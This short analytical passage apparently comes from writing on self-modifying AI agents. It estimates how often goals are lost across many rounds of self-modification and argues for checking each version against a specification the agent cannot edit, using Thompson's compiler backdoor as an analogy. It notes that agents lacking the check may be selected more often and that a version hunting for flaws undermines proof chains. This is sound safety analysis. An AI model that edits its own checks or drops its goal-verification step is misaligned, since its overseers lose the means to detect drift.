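To have a 99% chance of keeping a goal through 100 rounds, a system must lose it in no more than about one round in 10,000. Testing alone could hardly establish such a low rate, since even 10,000 trials would be expected to show only one failure.

The real figures could be better or worse, but repairs improve them a lot. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of losing the goal, and a check against the original specification has a 10% chance each round of restoring a lost goal. The probability that the goal is intact then settles at about 91%, however many rounds follow. The check needs a copy of the specification that the agent cannot edit. Without one, a later version has nothing to compare itself with, much as the clean source of Thompson's compiler gave no sign of the backdoor in its binary.

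If agents without the registry lookup score higher, they will be selected from the archive as parents more often, and the goal will disappear faster than the table shows.

The risk does not multiply in this way for a chain of proved compilers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification, the proof checker or the model of the processor contains a flaw that matters. If all the rounds share these parts, the chance that the chain is sound remains 99%, whether it has ten rounds or a thousand. This assumes that no version searches for such flaws, as a learned translator that retries after each rejection might.
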